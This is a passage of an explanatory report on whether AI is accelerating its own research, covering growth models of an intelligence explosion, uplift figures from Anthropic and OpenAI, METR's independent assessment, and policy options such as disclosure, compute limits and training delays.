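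Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, which especially weakens the pessimistic result.

More efficient algorithms would not remove this bottleneck by themselves. They reduce the computing power an experiment needs, but they also let the company train a more powerful model with the same chips, and testing ideas for that model takes correspondingly more computing power. Getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments would help. Researchers can already do this to some extent, and the computing-power objection is much weaker if AI systems can keep improving at it.

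### The length of each round

In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If this continued for ever, all the doublings together would take about 19 months. The equation gives a tenfold speed-up after 17 months and infinite progress two months later, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. Chan and colleagues do not expect this to happen, since researchers must solve some problems in sequence and chips can run only so fast.

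Ord shows that the infinity depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real improvement comes in rounds, in which each system helps to build its successor. He calls the length of one round the generation time. If every round takes three months, only four fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so ability at the end of the year is finite, however large the gains are. Growth can still speed up, for example from 10 per cent in one round to 20 in the next and 30 in the one after, but it never reaches a vertical asymptote.

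For progress to become infinite in a finite time, infinitely many rounds of improvement would have to fit into that time. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers that double the speed of the chips they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. But there is almost certainly a minimum time that each generation takes. According to Chan and colleagues, large training runs can take three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, and Ord mentions loops that take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software it works through. He expects such quick loops to run out of improvements soon if the model itself stays the same.

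He therefore thinks an explosion might pass through several phases. At first, human researchers produce steady exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When rounds cannot get shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches some limit, which might come from chips, training data or the design of the systems. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes room for between 6 and 16 further tenfold gains in efficiency, whereas the nine doublings in Chan and colleagues' example amount to fewer than three.

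For a government, how high the growth rate ends up matters more than the lack of an asymptote. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

His analysis also limits what any estimate of r can prove. A value above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, but it may fall as AI improves, and a value below 1 may rise. Doubling the number of researchers might also speed up progress by a smaller proportion when there are already vast numbers of them. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the standard assumption that this proportion is always the same. It still describes a technological explosion as probable once AI automates research.

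### How close current systems are

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress is already accelerating by itself, while people still do part of the research. They trace every route by which better algorithms affect the search for still better ones. One route is direct, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. Another runs through AI ability, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which help with research. For each step in a route, they ask by what percentage the result rises when its cause rises by 1 per cent. They multiply these numbers along each route, then add the products. Progress accelerates by itself if the sum exceeds 1. In the standard model, the direct route contributes 1 − β and the route through AI contributes λ, so the condition is again that λ exceeds β.

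They apply this to current systems using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year, so that efficiency grows in proportion to research effort. They estimate that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 raises a model's ECI score by about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must multiply research effort by 2.7, which means each point must raise research productivity by roughly 15 per cent.

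They estimate that the actual figure is about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which dates from early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold uplift, which is about 9 per cent a point when compounded over 16 points. The uplift would have had to be more than ninefold to reach 15 per cent a point.

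Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and a gain in engineering is not the same as a gain in research as a whole. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and they expect the figure to be rising, so the most recent points may have been worth more.

The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain too. In Chan and colleagues' example, efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, more than a sixfold gain each year. If that rate is right and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent, the same as the estimate. The conclusion that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself therefore depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress, which is also the quantity that matters most in Tadepalli's model.

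### Narrow and broad acceleration

Even a loop that passes this test might speed up only a few kinds of ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow abilities. AI could rapidly get better at optimising code, and probably at mathematics and other work that computers can check, while its ability to run a business or treat patients improved at the old pace. This could happen if practical abilities depend on data that better algorithms do not supply.

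They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, and it might not last. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. AI might also transform one part of model development while another part that it can't help with limits overall progress. Either would produce what they call a growth spurt.

But narrow progress could also lead to broader progress. An AI system that only tries to improve its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, and models could then quickly pick up many kinds of practical work. The case for broad acceleration depends largely on such discoveries, and nobody has a good way to estimate how likely they are.

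### Chips and the wider economy

AI can also help design better chips, and the income it generates can pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these feedback loops in one model, in which growth becomes explosive if together they outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years.

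Their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* estimates that AI would need to take over only 13 per cent of tasks in every sector to set off explosive growth. Hardware research contributes a great deal, because its returns have diminished more slowly than those in other fields. But the estimate assumes that the tasks left to people never hold up the rest. If they do, automation has to keep spreading quickly to sustain the explosion. Just above the threshold, the acceleration could also unfold over many decades.

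Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent. The figure is about 65 per cent for better chip technology and about 80 per cent for producing more chips. These two loops are slower because new factories take years to build, so an acceleration that depended on them would give governments more time than one driven by software alone.

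## How far AI has sped up AI research, and the policy response

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company where AI writes most of the code and runs many of the experiments, while people still choose most of the goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives success rates for its research agents. The main figures from the two companies are:

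| Company and measure | Change | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of merged code written by its Claude models | Low single digits in early 2025, over 80% by May 2026 | How much the code is worth |
| Anthropic: output with AI compared with none, as staff estimate it | Median of 4 times among 130 staff, March 2026 | Measured output, or the pace of AI progress |
| Anthropic: research work done with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | How important the work was |
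| OpenAI: agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 in August 2026 | Whether an agent's day is worth a person's |
| OpenAI: tasks of two to four hours that agents complete unaided | 23% in March 2026, 46% in October | Success on tasks that staff keep for themselves |

OpenAI's 46 per cent success rate is an average over different kinds of work. Its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over, so the average could rise because they learn what agents are good at, or fall because they trust agents with harder work.

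Anthropic's tests show a similar unevenness. The company measures how much each new model can speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is, but the improvement between models is large.

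Claude agents also ran a whole AI safety project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

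Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive path, and asked models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for a model from November 2025. Where the researcher's next step was already strong, however, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. Models are therefore getting better at choosing what to try, but the test is not evidence that they choose better than researchers do.

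### Why four times the output is not four times the progress

The fourfold figure in the table is an opinion, and opinions about AI's usefulness have been badly wrong before. In a METR experiment in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. AI has improved a great deal since then, but Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat below four. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of the company's staff for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

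Work done faster with AI can also be less valuable. METR (2026) points out in a survey on AI use that people take on extra tasks because AI does them quickly, including tasks that were not worth doing before. Claude once made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. But the company would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so the fixes may have been worth less than four years of useful work. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in its poll by asking staff only about projects they would have worked on anyway.

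Kwa (2026), giving his own view in a METR note with which some colleagues disagree, starts from code instead of opinions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumes that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not helped with the other half. A standard economic formula then gives:

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

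The uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.9 whether extra code is a poor or a good substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will have shifted their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster to produce eight times the code. If it is a good substitute, they will have spent more time coding, and a speed-up of about five times is enough.

A bigger problem is that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa's rough correction for this cuts the increase in code from eightfold to 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, the uplift falls to about 2. He considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, though the uplift could be higher if AI helps with work other than coding.

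Even a researcher who really is four times as productive does not make AI improve four times as fast, because experiments still need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses this formula:

speed of algorithmic progress = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in experimental computing power)^0.45

If researchers work four times as fast but have no extra computing power, algorithms improve a little over twice as fast. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, also estimates that a third of AI progress comes from bigger training runs, which do not grow just because researchers work faster. This lowers the overall speed-up to a factor of about 1.75.

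Estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace of progress differ widely. Redwood estimates about 5.3. Kwa gets 3.5 from the same formula, but he leaves out the contribution of bigger training runs. Anthropic wrote in April that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be about 40 if the observed uplift was 4.

Redwood is very sceptical of Anthropic's figure of 40. It considers exponents for labour between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which give a required uplift of about 21 to about 4. A required uplift of 40 would need an exponent of about 0.25. Anthropic has not published its method, so the disagreement may be about what the survey measured. Redwood guessed at the time that AI made Anthropic's staff only about 1.55 times as productive. If so, a survey answer of 40 might correspond to a much smaller real gain.

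### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast a company's models are improving and then ask why. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt by an outside group. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. The evaluators did not try out unreleased models themselves.

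Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's version of the ECI. Its 95 per cent interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, which may make the later rise look steeper than it was.

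Ramez Naam's earlier objection that Anthropic's gains look smaller on a public scale than on Anthropic's own still partly holds. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier results, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. But scores from newer, unreleased models have made it harder to dismiss the acceleration as the product of one unusual model.

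METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, but thinks other factors, such as hiring, probably mattered substantially in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. Under Redwood's formula, that would require a labour speed-up of about 4 times. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. The comparison is loose because METR's baseline includes months when AI was already helping, but it suggests that people still overestimate how much AI helps them.

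Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 per cent. If AI made researchers more productive, he argues, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, separate from the power used to train its main models. By Redwood's formula, doubling both labour and experimental computing power doubles the rate at which algorithms improve, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46. Tadepalli concludes that AI's direct share of the acceleration is below half. The extra computing power might still be an indirect effect of AI, if Anthropic bought it because AI had given researchers more ideas to test.

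Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers go faster. METR was free to state its conclusions and to say where redactions mattered, but readers have to trust its judgement. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

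None of this shows that AI progress now sustains its own acceleration. METR found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported early signs that it soon might. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

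### What governments can see

Chan and colleagues set out three policy priorities for an intelligence explosion: seeing what is happening, being able to steer and constrain it, and adapting to its effects. They argue that current reporting laws reveal too little about the AI that companies use internally. Anthropic, for example, had unreleased models that anyone following only product launches would have missed. To place these models on the same timeline as public ones, METR used the date when most employees got access.

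Voluntary disclosure fills part of this gap. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). In the private version of the same report, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. A government relying on the public version would not have learned how close the estimate was to twofold.

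METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The choice of threshold also matters. Anthropic's test in April was whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, so acceleration from extra computing power did not count. Kwa gives an example in which computing power grows eightfold in two years while AI makes researchers 3.5 times as productive. By the time AI's own contribution had doubled the pace, research would be about five times as fast. A government concerned with how much time it has left would need to track the total speedup, including the part that comes from computing power.

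### Slowing down

Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company would mostly change who was ahead. Verification would be difficult, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses equipment with many other purposes.

Companies have nevertheless slowed some of their work unilaterally. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 after a security incident, and it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

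Such measures may gain much less time than their length suggests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 per cent of its length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use any resulting improvements. The estimate has the uncertainties of any model of AI progress, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor for the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by even a month.

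OpenAI's experience suggests that restricting a single model has a limited effect too. When the company restricted its Astra model, other models took up about 85 per cent of the computing power this freed. That figure measures computer use, not research output. If the substitutes were less capable, research may have slowed by more than the remaining 15 per cent suggests.

A limit on computing power for research would apply no matter which model staff used, and Tadepalli thinks his analysis favours such rules. Enforcing a limit would require knowing how companies divide their computing power. METR planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through the assessment, before METR reached a conclusion.

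Anthropic is also trying a delay in the feedback loop. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. That is about 15 per cent of the time between models if they arrive every three months, and nearly half if they arrive every month. A fixed wait would therefore slow the loop more as the loop sped up, provided the newest model was doing much of the research and the company kept to the rule when waiting meant giving up more progress.

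People can start adapting to AI progress without an agreement to slow it down. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic cybersecurity programme, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic reports that the difficulty in cyber-defence has shifted from finding such flaws to patching them fast enough. Software companies and governments can work on faster patching now, and they will need it even if AI research gets no faster.
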